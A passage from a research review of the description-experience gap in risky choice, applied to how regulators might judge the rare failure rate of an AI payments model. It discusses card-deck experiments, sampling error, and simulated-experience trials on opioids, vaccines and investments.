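The official's choice probably depends more on whether waiting looks safe to her than on whether it is safe. Hertwig and Wulff make a related point about vaccination. Between 2 and 16 in every 10,000 children who receive the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine have a seizure brought on by fever. Hertwig and Wulff expect parents who read only about this risk to overweight it and become less willing to vaccinate. If a fact sheet also gives the odds of harm without the vaccine, such as the harm that rubella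 does to unborn children, parents should overweight both risks, so that the side effect no longer has undue influence on their decision.

By the same reasoning, a report that describes the rare harms of deploying a model but omits those of waiting would make waiting look risk-free. Mixing the formats could be just as misleading. Suppose a company sends the official 100 random transcripts from its model, almost certainly all clean, along with a written warning that a delay has a 1% chance of letting a dangerous competitor take over the market. She would then err in the company's favour twice, underweighting the risk of deploying because of the transcripts and overweighting the risk of waiting because of the stated probability.

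### The order in which outcomes arrive

A rare event is less likely than a common one to be among the last few outcomes a person sees. If people give recent outcomes extra weight, a tendency psychologists call recency, they tend to underweight rare events even after a large sample. Hertwig and colleagues tested this by splitting each student's draws in half. The average payoffs in the second half predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

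Later studies disagreed. Of the 21 results that Wulff and colleagues tabulated, ten showed recency, two showed the opposite, and nine showed no effect of order. Their analysis of the raw data explains much of the conflict. The later draws predicted people's choices better than the earlier ones, by about 4 to 8 percentage points, when people decided for themselves when to stop, but not when the experimenter set the number of draws.

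Wulff and colleagues think people may stop drawing as soon as they see something that decides their choice. In that case, the last outcomes would predict the choice even if people remembered all their draws equally well, and this recency would not by itself cause underweighting. Another possibility is that people who can stop at any time update their opinion after every draw, while people with a fixed number of draws wait until the end. The evidence doesn't yet favour either explanation.

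The order of the transcripts probably matters little if the official reads a fixed set from beginning to end. It matters more if she reads until she feels satisfied, because the company could influence her decision by choosing which transcripts come first. A random order and a fixed number would prevent this. A fixed number alone may not be enough, because in the Australian experiment the last ten of 100 draws predicted the samplers' choices better than the first ten did, although a comparison of the two halves showed no such effect.

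When people choose repeatedly, they can be slow to react to a rare loss. Erev describes experiments in which people chose 100 times between a sure payoff of zero and a gamble, with full feedback. After a rare loss, they avoided the gamble least three rounds later and most 11 to 16 rounds later. His explanation is that people look for past situations that resemble the present one. Just after a rare loss, they can find only a few, and in most of those a second loss did not follow. The rounds go by quickly and the losses are small, so these round counts are a poor basis for estimating how many weeks regulators would take to react. But the finding contradicts the assumption that people are always most cautious immediately after an incident.

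### The hot-stove effect

A single bad outcome can instead make people overweight a rare event. Psychologists call this the hot-stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and may then avoid even cold ones. It arises with partial feedback, where people see outcomes only for the options they choose. Someone with too favourable a first impression of an option keeps choosing it until further outcomes correct her, but someone with too unfavourable an impression avoids the option and so never sees the outcomes that would correct her.

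Suppose regulators in 100 countries each allow the payments model a trial of 1,000 tasks. If the model fails on 1 in 10,000 tasks, about 90 regulators will see no failures and let it continue. The other ten or so will see at least one failure, so they will measure a failure rate of at least 1 in 1,000, or ten times the true rate. If they then ban the model, they will collect no more data to correct their estimates, while most of the 90 will have a fairly accurate estimate after a few years.

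The students in Australia showed some signs of this. In one of the problems with a rare bad outcome, those with partial feedback chose the gamble significantly less often than those with full feedback, who could see from the other button's results that the loss was unusual. On average, though, both groups still chose as if they underweighted rare events.

Outside the laboratory, the caution can last much longer. Hertwig and Wulff cite research finding that people who lived through economic shocks such as the Great Depression later took fewer financial risks. They also cite a study in which young drivers made fewer rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns for at least two months after a severe collision. In the third month they drove less cautiously again, but still took fewer risks than before the crash. Drivers have to keep driving, so their safe trips gradually offset the memory of the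 crash. A regulator who has banned a model gets no further experience of it unless she arranges some, for example by allowing tests with simulated payments or by following the results in countries that kept the model.

When the rare event is a catastrophe, too much caution may do less harm than too little. Regulators who are too relaxed about misdirected payments learn from the failures that follow, but if they are too relaxed about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, they might learn of their mistake only from the attack.

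### Higher stakes, smaller probabilities and other readers

Hertwig and colleagues paid their students two cents a point, so a loss of 32 points cost 64 cents. Wulff and colleagues compared studies that paid people according to their choices with studies that didn't, and found no difference in the gap. That is only mildly reassuring, because it compares very small stakes with none. In an experiment that raised the payments tenfold, people took a median of 33 draws instead of 11. An official with $50 million at stake would presumably take even more samples, but at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 she would probably see no failures whether she read 33 transcripts or 330.

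Very bad outcomes may also come to mind more easily than small losses. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* argues that a person with little time to decide should think about the most extreme consequences more often than their probability alone would justify. Its model assumes that when people imagine the possible outcomes of an action, extreme ones are more likely to occur to them. If this is right, readers of transcripts may underweight a catastrophe less than the students underweighted a 64-cent loss. But the readers would first have to think of the catastrophe, and transcripts that show no failure give them no reason to do so.

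A more serious limitation is that the probabilities tested were much higher than the payments model's failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Researchers in this field usually call an event rare if its probability is 20% or less, and the lowest probability in the 2004 experiment was 2.5%, which is 250 times the model's rate. The gap of 13.3 points, or even 20 points, may not apply at 1 in 10,000.

At such low probabilities, almost everyone who draws a small sample sees no loss, so the gap between the two groups depends mainly on how people respond to the stated odds. Erev recounts that Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to choose between a hypothetical sure loss of 5 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Only 20% took the gamble. If a second group drew 20 outcomes from the same gamble, about 98% of them would never see the loss and nearly all would presumably accept the gamble, making the gap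 almost 80 points. But in the insurance experiments, many people ignored a small stated risk. If most readers of a report did the same, both groups would accept the risk and there would be almost no gap. The format of an AI risk report could therefore matter much more than it did in these experiments, or much less.

Finally, most of the participants were students with no prior experience of the gambles, whereas professionals often have experience of the risks they judge. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, which causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Doctors and parents can read the same figure, but doctors have also seen many children receive the vaccine without harm, which might explain why the two groups sometimes disagree about it.

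A developer's staff may be in the doctors' position, having watched thousands of test runs end well, while the official has only the number in the report. If the laboratory pattern holds for them, staff would tend to underweight a rare failure and the official to overweight it, even if they agreed on the failure rate. Training in statistics could help the staff, since anyone who knows the 3/p rule can work out that a few thousand clean runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. But training may not be enough, because more than a third of the students who had read the odds took the gamble, even though they could have calculated an expected loss of 3.2 points.

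## Experiments that equalise the information or give readers both forms

An official who reads 100 clean transcripts may worry less about a failure than one who reads "1 failure in 10,000 tasks" simply because she has never seen one. Or sampling may make people give rare events less weight even when the sample contains them at the right rate. A better sample could fix the first problem but not the second.

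Psychologists have argued about this since 2006, when Fox and Hadar reanalysed the Technion students' choices, replacing the true probabilities with the frequencies each student had seen. Prospect theory, with its usual overweighting of small probabilities, then explained the samplers' choices fairly well. This suggested that the students had weighed probabilities in the usual way, but that the frequencies they saw had misled them about the true odds. Fox and two of the researchers behind the Technion experiment later co-wrote *Beware of black swans* (de Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues, 2014), which reviews the dispute. They and their coauthors agree that missed events explain part of the gap, but say that a smaller gap remains when people have seen every outcome in its true proportion.

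### Giving samplers and readers the same information

The simplest way to reduce sampling error is to get people to draw more, either by paying them more or by requiring a fixed number of draws, such as 100. Experimenters can remove the error completely by having people sample without replacement until they have seen every outcome, for example by going through a whole deck of cards once. A computer can also control the draws so that the observed frequencies match the true probabilities.

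Yoking instead adjusts the reader's description to match another participant's sample. If one participant draws eight times and sees one loss, the experimenter tells another participant that the chance of a loss is 12.5%. Finally, researchers can leave the experiment unchanged and analyse only matched trials, in which the frequencies the sampler saw happened to be close to the true probabilities.

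Wulff and colleagues collected the gaps that remained after each method:

| Method | Remaining gap, in percentage points | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | 13.0 | Some sampling error remains |
| Large fixed sample | 14.8, 14.8, 19.8 | Participants can't decide when to stop |
| Large fixed sample without replacement | 18.7, 22.7 | Each draw changes the odds of the next |
| Draws steered by a computer | 26.1, 4.1 | Draws are no longer independent |
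| Yoking | 4.8, 10.0 | Some choices become trivial |
| Matched trials | 3.5 | Few trials qualify |

The weighted mean gap is 14.8 points, compared with an average of about 10 points across all free-sampling studies. This doesn't mean that removing sampling error widens the gap, because most choices in the studies with a fixed number of draws included a sure amount, which produces a gap of about 20 points even without any correction. From that baseline, the methods reduced the gap by roughly a quarter. This estimate is rough because it compares different studies, and because two experiments with the same steering method produced the largest gap in the table and one of the smallest.

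The side effects matter most for yoking. Suppose a gamble pays 32 points with a probability of 10%, and the sampler never sees the 32. The yoked reader then has to choose between a certain 0 and a certain 3. Both the reader and the sampler will take the 3, for a reason unrelated to how they weigh rare events. Enough pairs like this could hide a real difference in weighting.

Wulff and colleagues also ran their own matched analysis on 41,223 choices. They kept only the 3,681 in which the sampler had seen the nonzero outcome at close to its true frequency, for example in 9% to 11% of draws when its chance was 10%. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data, and was also clear across all the matched choices combined. They conclude that sampling error may be enough to produce a gap but isn't necessary for one.

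Matching has its own weakness. A 10% event cannot make up 9% to 11% of a sample of fewer than ten draws, so the method selects people who sampled fairly patiently, and they may also choose differently from the others.

### The Nottingham card decks

Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tried to separate the possible causes of the gap in one experiment. They randomly assigned 198 people at the University of Nottingham to five groups. Everyone chose between sure amounts of money and gambles on virtual decks of 40 cards in two colours, where one colour usually paid £16 and the other nothing.

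One group read the percentage of each colour. Another drew all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck, and had a record of the draws on screen while choosing. The remaining groups each differed from another group in one respect, so that a comparison would isolate one possible cause:

- A group without the record had to rely on memory.
- A group with the record didn't know that the 40 cards were the whole deck, which left them unsure of the odds.
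- A group with the record and the same uncertainty drew only 18 cards, too few to match the true odds.

Cubitt and colleagues first counted how often people chose as if they overweighted the rare colour. People who read the odds did so 9.35 percentage points more often than people who sampled, almost exactly the average gap in earlier research. When the researchers tested each cause alone, only seeing the rare colour less often than its true probability had a statistically significant effect.

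This is good evidence that missed events matter, but weaker evidence that nothing else does, because each group had only about 40 people. The gap between those who read the odds and those who drew the whole deck without a record was slightly larger than the average in earlier research, yet it wasn't statistically significant. The experiment was too small to reliably detect a gap of the usual size, so it can't rule out smaller ones.

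The researchers then used people's choices to work out how much each gamble was worth to them, and derived the decision weights from those values. The table shows the median weights for two rare events, calculated from figures in the 2020 working paper by Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer.

| How people learned the odds | 2.5% chance of winning £16 | 2.5% chance of winning nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Read the percentages | 9.6% | 15.7% |
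| Drew the whole deck, with a record | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| Same, without knowing it was the whole deck | 4.8% | 15.1% |
| Drew the whole deck, without a record | 1.9% | 10.7% |
| Drew 18 cards and saw the rare colour too seldom | 1.2% | 0.1% |

People who had seen the whole deck still mostly gave these rare events more weight than their probability of 2.5%, though often less weight than people who had read the odds. The one exception was the weight of 1.9% in the group without a record, which was not significantly different from 2.5%.

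The bottom row shows the effect of missing an event. A deck with a 2.5% chance of winning nothing has one losing card, and someone who draws 18 of the 40 cards has a 55% chance of not seeing it. The screen still showed these people what each colour paid when they made their choices, so they knew that the gamble could pay nothing. But after 18 draws without a losing card, they treated that result as almost impossible. An official who is told of a risk and then reads a stack of transcripts in which it never occurs is in a similar position.

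The right-hand column is closer to an AI failure because its rare event is the bad one. In that column, none of the differences between readers and people who had drawn the whole deck was statistically significant. The clearest evidence of a difference beyond sampling error came from rare wins, which people without a record weighted significantly less than people who had read the odds did. The bad outcome in this experiment was winning nothing, and nobody lost money, so the results may not hold for a $50 million loss.

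### Less overweighting, or real underweighting

Aydogan and Gao (2016), in *Are Black Swans Really Ignored?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Their participants also sampled everything without replacement, so they saw the true odds. The researchers first measured how much each person valued different amounts of money, so that they could separate this from how the person weighted probabilities. Sampling weakened the overweighting of small probabilities but did not reverse it. They call this a "de-biasing effect" because it moved people's weights closer to the true probabilities. They too studied only gains.

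They also explain how averaging can make samplers as a group seem to weigh a rare event less than readers do, even when everyone uses the same weighting function. Suppose the true chance of the event is 10%. Half the samplers never see it, and the other half see it once in five draws, or 20% of the time, so the average observed frequency is correct. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights for losses, a person who reads "10%" gives the event a weight of 17%. The samplers who saw the event give it about 26%, and those who never saw it give it zero, for an average of 13%.

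The two sides of this dispute also use measures that make different assumptions. Most early studies counted choices and compared them with the true probabilities. This method requires no theory of choice, but it assumes that a choice reveals how someone weighs the rare event. However, a person who prefers a sure $1 to a 10% chance of $10 might weigh the 10% correctly and feel that $10 is less than ten times as good as $1.

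Researchers who use model-based studies try to separate how people value money from how they weight probabilities. They have to assume that a theory such as prospect theory describes choices well enough, and they usually also assume that people believe the frequencies they saw. The second assumption has some support. Cubitt and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.97 between the frequencies people experienced and the probabilities they later judged. But the assumption is strange for someone who has seen no failures, because it implies that she thinks failure is impossible.

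Modelling hasn't settled the question either. Wulff and colleagues tabulated analyses that estimated weights after sampling. Twelve found underweighting and 14 found overweighting. Three found weaker overweighting than with stated odds, one found roughly accurate weights, and two were inconclusive. The studies differed in how people sampled and how the researchers fitted the weights, so counting results can't resolve the question.

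The true probability is the more useful standard for the official, because failures will occur at that rate whatever she saw in her transcripts.

### Whether samplers should be less certain

Someone who reads "20%" knows the probability, but someone who sees one success in five draws has to infer it. Klingebiel and Zhu argue that this difference remains even after yoking, when both people are given the same frequency, and that it may justify different choices.

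They give the example of a manager who can keep an old product that returns $2 million or launch a new one that returns either $12 million or nothing. Launching is better on average if the chance of success is above one in six. She has watched five similar launches, and one succeeded. If she began by thinking every success rate was equally likely, there is now a 26% chance that the true rate is below one in six and the old product is better. If someone had told her that the rate was exactly 20%, that chance would be zero.

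They tested this idea by comparing people who drew samples, people who saw a written record of the draws and people who read the same frequencies as stated probabilities. Across two experiments, with 214 students and 299 online workers, about a third of the overall gap was between those who saw the record and those who read the stated probabilities, though neither group had drawn samples. The other two thirds was between those who drew samples and those who saw the record, but that difference was not statistically significant.

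People who had samples also responded more to the strength of the evidence. When a sample strongly favoured one option, they chose it more often than people who had read odds that showed which option was better. Klingebiel and Zhu therefore think that some apparent underweighting is sensible statistical reasoning.

Uncertainty might make samplers choose less uniformly, but it is not in itself a reason to give a rare event less weight. Under the same starting assumption, the manager's average estimate of the success rate after one success in five is two in seven, or 29%. The new product's expected return is then $3.4 million, compared with $2.4 million if she knew the rate was 20%. A manager who goes by expected returns should therefore be keener to launch after seeing the sample than if she knew the rate was 20%, despite the 26% chance that the old product is better.

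The same calculation would make the official more cautious. If she began by thinking every failure rate equally likely and then read 100 clean transcripts, her average estimate would be 1 in 102, far above the true rate of 1 in 10,000. She probably has good reasons to start with a lower estimate, but her uncertainty can't justify treating the failure as impossible.

The evidence on whether uncertainty changes choices is also mixed. Klingebiel and Zhu cite the Nottingham experiment as a sign that it does, because one group knew that its 40 cards were the whole deck and another didn't. Cubitt and colleagues found no significant difference between those two groups.

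### A gap without any sampling

Some of the best evidence that sampling error isn't the whole explanation comes from people who read the odds and took no samples. De Palma and colleagues describe experiments by Fox and others in which participants read about a game with a 12-sided die. One version said that the game paid $150 if the die landed on 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise, and people responded as prospect theory predicts. Another version listed the 12 numbers on separate lines of a table, two with $150 and ten with $0. The odds were identical and fully stated, but people's preferences reversed and resembled those of people who sample outcomes.

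The proposed explanation is attention. In the short version, the prize and the zero each take up one phrase, so readers give them similar attention although the zero is five times as likely. In the table, zeros fill ten of the 12 lines and draw more attention. Sampling has the same effect because common outcomes appear repeatedly. A company's grid of 10,000 squares with one red square might therefore make a failure seem less important than the sentence "1 failure in 10,000 tasks" would, even though the grid leaves nothing out. Fox and colleagues did not test odds nearly that low.

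They also got samplers to choose much like people who had read the odds. Participants drew coloured cards and learned what each colour paid only after they had finished, so to evaluate the gamble they had to recall how common each colour had been and match it to its payment. Participants who knew the payments from the start chose like ordinary samplers.

Participants in the Nottingham experiment also drew colours first and learned the payments at the choice stage, according to the instructions in the working paper. If Fox and colleagues are right, that order alone would have made the samplers behave more like readers. The experiment may therefore have understated how much sampling changes people's choices when they can see at every draw whether the outcome is good or bad. Someone reading a transcript of a misdirected payment can see immediately that the outcome is bad.

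### What a better sample could fix

The Nottingham weights give a rough idea of how much of the gap a company could close by sending the official a better sample. Suppose they applied to a 2.5% chance of losing $1 million, which is an expected loss of $25,000. An official who read the odds would pay up to $157,000 to remove the risk. One who had seen a complete sample, with a record, would pay $102,000, and one whose sample had missed the loss would pay $1,000. In this example, a better sample closes most of the gap, and the official who saw it would still pay an amount closer to the expected loss than the official who read the odds. The reviews of choice counts suggest that a better sample would close less of the gap, since most of it remained in those studies.

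At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the company should first deal with the problem of samples that miss failures, whichever estimate is right. Almost every official who reads a small random sample will see no failures, so how she would have weighed one hardly matters. The dispute about weighting becomes important once the company has solved that problem, for instance by adding extra failures to the sample. These experiments don't show how she would respond to such a sample, because their participants saw rare events at the true rate or at whatever rate chance produced.

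### Reading the odds and seeing outcomes

A company could also send the official both the failure rate and a set of transcripts. If the two formats skew her judgement in opposite directions, seeing both might make it more accurate. That depends on whether people use both when they judge the risk.

In *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur cite four studies in which people who had both kinds of information about every option relied mainly on experience. If the official does the same, 100 clean transcripts could cancel much of the effect of a printed failure rate, although they add almost no information to it. However, Klingebiel and Zhu mention a study by Newell and Rakow in which people made better decisions with both stated probabilities and sample outcomes than with the probabilities alone, so extra outcomes can apparently help, at least when they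 don't mislead.

Timing may affect which kind of information people give more weight. Tiede and colleagues describe work by Garcia and others in which participants learned about one option through feedback and later compared it with an option whose odds they read. Participants seemed to neglect their earlier experience and decide by whether the described option was good or bad on average. An official who has the failure rate in front of her when she decides might likewise give it more weight than transcripts she read a month earlier. Nobody has tested this with risk reports, and the experiment with coloured cards shows that the order of information can matter in other ways too.

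Tiede and colleagues studied a slightly different mixture, in which people read the odds of one option and sampled the other. The official would face this choice if she had transcripts from the payments model but only an error rate for human clerks. In the first of two experiments, 219 students each made more than 100 choices between gambles. Some read the odds of both options, some sampled both, and some read the odds of one and sampled the other.

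The researchers fitted prospect theory to the frequencies that people had seen, using a parameter like the δ in Tversky and Kahneman's formula, where 1 means accurate weights and lower values mean more overweighting of small probabilities. The parameter was 0.81 for people who read about both options and 0.62 for people who sampled both. For people who read about one option and sampled the other, it was 0.74 for the first and 0.66 for the second, a difference too small to be reliable. These people seem to have put both options on a common scale, and they showed no clear preference for either format.

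In the first experiment, this scale fell between those of people who read about both options and people who sampled both. In the second, conducted online, people who read about one option and sampled the other weighed probabilities just as people who read about both did. In both experiments, people who sampled both options overweighted rare events more than people who read about both, the reverse of the usual gap. Tiede and colleagues attribute the reversal to larger samples and to the use of mostly problems without a guaranteed amount.

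For the official, this makes a mixed report somewhat less worrying, because seeing transcripts for the model and a stated error rate for the clerks need not lead her to judge what she knows about each by a different standard. But using the same standard can't correct for a failure that is missing from her transcripts. If she has seen no misdirected payments from the model and reads that clerks misdirect 1 in 1,000, she will still compare the clerks' errors with zero.

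Summaries can cause the same problem when they describe past outcomes instead of the underlying odds. Yechiam and colleagues found that repeated summaries of this kind made people underweight rare events even more. A monthly failure count sent to a regulator is one such summary. If the payments model handles 1,000 tasks a month and fails on 1 in 10,000, about nine in ten monthly reports will show no failures, and there is a 30% chance that all 12 reports in a year will show none.

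## Trials of simulated experience in medicine, finance and natural hazards

The company could give the official a simulator instead of a stack of transcripts, and she could watch the payments model handle one transfer after another. Psychologists call this simulated experience. Researchers in medicine and finance have compared it with written figures. Some of the participants faced the decision in their own lives, unlike the students who chose between gambles in the laboratory.

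A simulator could improve the official's estimate of the failure rate, change how much she worries about it, or change what she does, and it could have any one of these effects without the others.

### Opioid risks in a table or a simulation

In Germany, about 80% of long-term prescriptions for strong opioids go to people with chronic non-cancer pain, although there is little evidence that the drugs help them in the long run. Wegwarth, Ludwig and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Simulated-Experience and Descriptive Formats on Perceiving Risks*, recruited 300 of these patients and randomly assigned half to each of two formats.

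Half of the patients saw a fact box, a table of how many patients in 100 have each benefit and harm on strong opioids, and on other painkillers or a placebo. The other half pressed a play button and watched the same outcomes change over a year of treatment. To make reading the table less passive, the researchers hid each number until the patient moved the mouse over it. Both groups had to stay on the page for at least three minutes.

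None of the harms was very rare. Among 100 patients on strong opioids, 6 misuse the drug or become addicted, 8 have a fall or fracture, 27 feel dizzy, and 65 have nausea, constipation or vomiting. The simulation also showed each harm at its full rate, so no patient could miss one through an unlucky sample. We therefore can't learn from this trial how a simulator would work when most users never see the failure.

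Patients gave a number out of 100 for each of the four harms and two benefits, once before and once just after seeing the fact box or simulation. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true figure. Averaged over the six questions, 9% of answers were correct beforehand in both groups. Afterwards, 59% were correct in the fact box group and 51% in the simulation group, a small but statistically significant advantage for the fact box (p = .031).

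The fact box had its largest advantage on falls and fractures, where 38% of its readers answered correctly, compared with 23% of those who watched the simulation. Answers had to be within 10% of the true figure, 8, so the only correct whole number was 8 itself. The two groups' average answers were almost the same, at 10.6 and 10.4. On this question, the fact box seems to have helped patients remember the exact figure without giving them a better general sense of the risk.

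The team also ran the comparison with health professionals. *Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats* (Wegwarth, Spies and colleagues, 2022) tested 300 general practitioners and 300 pain specialists. *Educating Pharmacists on the Risks of Strong Opioids* (Wegwarth, Wind and colleagues, 2021) tested 300 pharmacists.

| Group | More accurate estimates | Reported behaviour nine months later |
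|---|---|---|
| Patients | Fact box, slightly | 57% had reduced or stopped opioids after the simulation, 41% after the fact box |
| General practitioners | No clear difference | Strong opioids for 1.9 fewer patients in 100 after the simulation |
| Pain specialists | No clear difference | Strong opioids for 2.0 fewer patients in 100 after the simulation |
| Pharmacists | Fact box | No difference between the groups in advice on alternatives |

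The simulation did not make estimates more accurate overall in any of the four groups, but it led patients and both kinds of doctor to report a larger move away from strong opioids.

The professionals also learned less from either format than one might expect. Of every 100 patients on strong opioids, 41 get substantial pain relief. Even with a more generous margin of 15%, fewer than one doctor in ten gave the correct figure after seeing the evidence, compared with 47% of patients who saw the fact box and 35% of those who saw the simulation. The pharmacists' average answer was still 67 after the fact box and 73 after the simulation. Wegwarth and colleagues suspect that doctors were exhausted or short of time during the pandemic. Doctors and pharmacists may also have trusted their memories of their own patients over the new figures. If so, an official with years of experience in banking software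 might be hard to persuade with either format.

### From intention to action

Both formats changed patients' intentions by about the same amount. Immediately afterwards, 51% of the fact box group and 55% of the simulation group were considering a change in their opioid use, up from about a quarter in each group. The groups also had similar opinions on whether the drugs' benefits outweighed their harms.

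The difference appeared over the next nine months, when 41.5% of patients in the simulation group reported taking less and 15.3% reported stopping, compared with 34.1% and 7.3% in the fact box group (p = .030). Patients in the simulation group largely did what they had planned, while fewer people in the fact box group changed their use than had planned to.

Wegwarth and colleagues suggest that the simulation helped patients see that the benefits come early and the serious harms build up later. If so, this extra information may have mattered as much as the simulated format, since a fact box gives figures for only one point in time. A table with a column for every three months would show the same changes, so comparing the simulation with that table would be a fairer test of whether watching outcomes unfold makes any difference.

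The evidence on behaviour is weaker than the evidence on accuracy, because nobody checked prescriptions or medical records. About a fifth of the patients did not answer the later survey. If all of them had kept taking the same dose, the share of patients who reduced their dose or stopped would be 45% after the simulation and 34% after the fact box, and the difference would narrowly miss statistical significance. In the doctors' trials, more than a quarter did not answer. The doctors who answered saw the prescription rates they had intended nine months earlier and moved a slider to show what they had actually done, which may have encouraged them to report that they had kept to their plans.

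The pharmacists' trial gives the least support to the simulation. A direct comparison after nine months found no difference between the pharmacists who saw the simulation and those who saw the fact box. Wegwarth and colleagues conclude that the simulation changed pharmacists' advice more, because those who saw it recommended three of four alternative treatments significantly more often than before, while those who saw the fact box did so for only one. But a significant change in one group and an insignificant change in another don't show that the groups differ. The changes were also small. For example, pharmacists in the simulation group recommended lifestyle changes to 67 patients in 100, up from 65.

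### A vaccine, and risks per 100,000

Wegwarth, Mansmann and colleagues later tried a simulation with much lower probabilities in *Vaccination Intention Following Receipt of Vaccine Information Through Interactive Simulation vs Text* (2023). They recruited 1,255 adults in Germany who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine and were undecided about getting one, and randomly assigned them to a text or an interactive simulation with the same content. Both gave the number of people in 100,000 who would be infected, go to hospital or die with and without the vaccine, and the number who would have side effects.

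Afterwards, 19.5% of the simulation group were more willing to get the vaccine than before, compared with 15.3% of the text group. The simulation had a larger effect on people's view of the vaccine's benefits and harms, which became more favourable for 32.6% of the simulation group and 18.0% of the text group. By chance, the simulation group had started out more sceptical, so its views could shift further in the vaccine's favour. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

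The researchers did not ask participants to estimate the probabilities, and did not check who later got the vaccine. The simulation may have helped people understand the risks, or it may only have been more persuasive. The opioid simulation made people more cautious about a drug, while the vaccine simulation made them more willing to accept a vaccine, so the format doesn't simply frighten or reassure people. Both simulations moved people towards what the medical evidence supported. A company could presumably use the same technique to make its assumptions about a model more persuasive, whether or not they were right.

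The comparison with text doesn't show whether the simulation worked better than an ordinary picture would have. Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024), in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, reviewed studies that compared ways of showing health risks to laypeople. They found 181 studies of graphics, only 24 of which used animation or interaction. Some of the 24 simulated experience with a slide show of people with and without a disease, a spinner with segments for different outcomes, or a grid of squares that people clicked to find out who was ill.

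Compared with static graphics, these simulations did not improve people's knowledge, recall or perception of risk, and often did not change what people intended to do. Simulations sometimes did better than numbers alone, but Ancker and colleagues point out that people who saw only numbers had no picture. In one experiment with a related technique, people performed worse when the icons in a chart moved than when they stayed still. The review also found no strong evidence that people preferred simulations.

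Static graphics also cost much less to make than simulators, so a company should compare the two on the same risk before it builds a simulator for regulators. The opioid and vaccine trials didn't compare simulations with charts, because their comparison groups saw a table of numbers or a text.

### Worry about a child's disease

In the opioid trials, groups with similar estimates and opinions reported different behaviour. Emotion is one possible reason. Weber (2006) argues in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* that worry drives decisions about managing risk, and that people who are not alarmed by a hazard don't take precautions. An official might accept that a model fails once in 10,000 tasks and still do nothing because the number doesn't worry her.

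Tyszka and Sawicki (2011), in *Affective and Cognitive Factors Influencing Sensitivity to Probabilistic Information*, measured worry directly. They asked 161 female students in Warsaw to imagine planning a pregnancy and learning from a doctor that the child might have a genetic disease. Each student considered five probabilities, from 1% to 20%, and marked on a scale how worried she was, how high the risk seemed, and how much pain she would accept to prevent the disease.

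One group learned each probability by watching 100 photographs in quick succession. For a probability of 3%, three of the photographs showed a child with Down's syndrome and 97 showed a healthy child. The other groups saw the probability written as "3 in 100", described as an urn with 3 black balls and 97 white ones, or drawn as a chart of 100 coloured figures.

Students who watched the photographs were less worried and would accept less pain. Small samples can't explain this, because everyone saw the disease at exactly the stated rate. Tyszka and Sawicki infer that the sequence reduced the usual overweighting of small probabilities. That is plausible, but there is no correct amount of worry about a 3% risk, so the sequence might equally have left students too calm. Lower worry also didn't go with lower judged risk in this experiment, since students who read the frequency as a number rated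 the risk itself lowest.

In a second experiment, with 176 students, the researchers varied how emotional the material was. In the written formats, some students saw a photograph of a severely affected child with the words or numbers, and others saw only the words or numbers. The sequence showed either photographs or the labels "healthy child" and "unhealthy child". The researchers then compared how worried students were about a 20% risk and a 1% risk. The formats gave similar results without photographs, but when photographs were included, students who read the odds responded much less to the difference in probability, while those who watched the sequence still responded to it.

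Tyszka and Sawicki's explanation is that people process a sequence intuitively, and that emotion interferes less with this than with deliberate reasoning about numbers. They add that students may have got used to a photograph after seeing it repeatedly. The design also suggests a simpler explanation. Students who read the odds saw the same photograph whether the risk was 1% or 20%. Those who watched the sequence saw an affected child once at 1% and 20 times at 20%, so they could judge the size of the risk from the photographs alone.

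Whichever explanation is right, the result matters for reports that combine a number with an upsetting example. If the company attached a ruined customer's transcript to its failure rate, an official might react about the same to 1 in 100 as to 1 in 10,000. An official who read a complete sequence of transcripts would easily notice the difference.

However, a complete sequence is rarely practical for an AI failure. Each photograph took 0.9 seconds including the pause, so a sequence of 100 lasted a minute and a half. At that speed, a sequence of 10,000 outcomes with one failure would take two and a half hours, and a million outcomes would take more than ten days. Tyszka and Sawicki accept that their format does not suit a risk of one in a million, and suggest comparisons with more familiar risks instead.

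### Investment simulators

In finance, early results favoured simulation. *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays*, by Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013), introduced a "risk tool" for people deciding how to divide their money between a risky fund and a safe one. The user picks a split and draws possible returns one at a time, and the tool adds each draw to a chart. People who used the tool saw less risk in the fund, felt better informed and more confident, and invested more in it than people who had the risk explained in other ways.

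Bradbury and others found something similar in 2015. Their 535 participants chose one of five financial products, ran simulations of them, and chose again. They took more risk the second time and didn't regret it.

*Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?* (Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff, 2024) tested the idea on a larger scale, with 3,804 people in four online studies. Participants divided £100 between a stock and a deposit over 20 rounds, each representing a quarter of a year. Except for a control group, which had no such help, they first learned about the investments from written figures, sampled returns, a graph of the distribution or a version of the risk tool.

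In the first study, the stock returned an average of 2.16% a quarter and the deposit a guaranteed 0.83%. The format made no difference to how much people invested. Participants using each format put between 50% and 55% of their money into the stock, and the control group invested a similar share. Two further studies with clearer instructions, one of them also with larger bonuses, found the same result.

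The four formats also left people with equally poor estimates, although each gave them the means to see that a loss after five years was fairly unlikely. When the researchers asked how often £100 in the stock would be worth less after five years, the average answer was between 38 and 40 times in 100 for every format. If the quarterly returns are independent, the true figure is about 12 in 100.

Lejarraga and colleagues can't fully explain why their results differ from the earlier ones. Participants in the earlier experiments made a single decision, while theirs made 20 and saw the result of each. But the formats made no difference even to the first decision. Quarterly returns also look smaller than annual ones, which might have made the stock less tempting. For now, the newer studies deserve more weight, because they had about two and a half times as many people in each group and the researchers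 preregistered the two main ones.

### A stock that occasionally crashes

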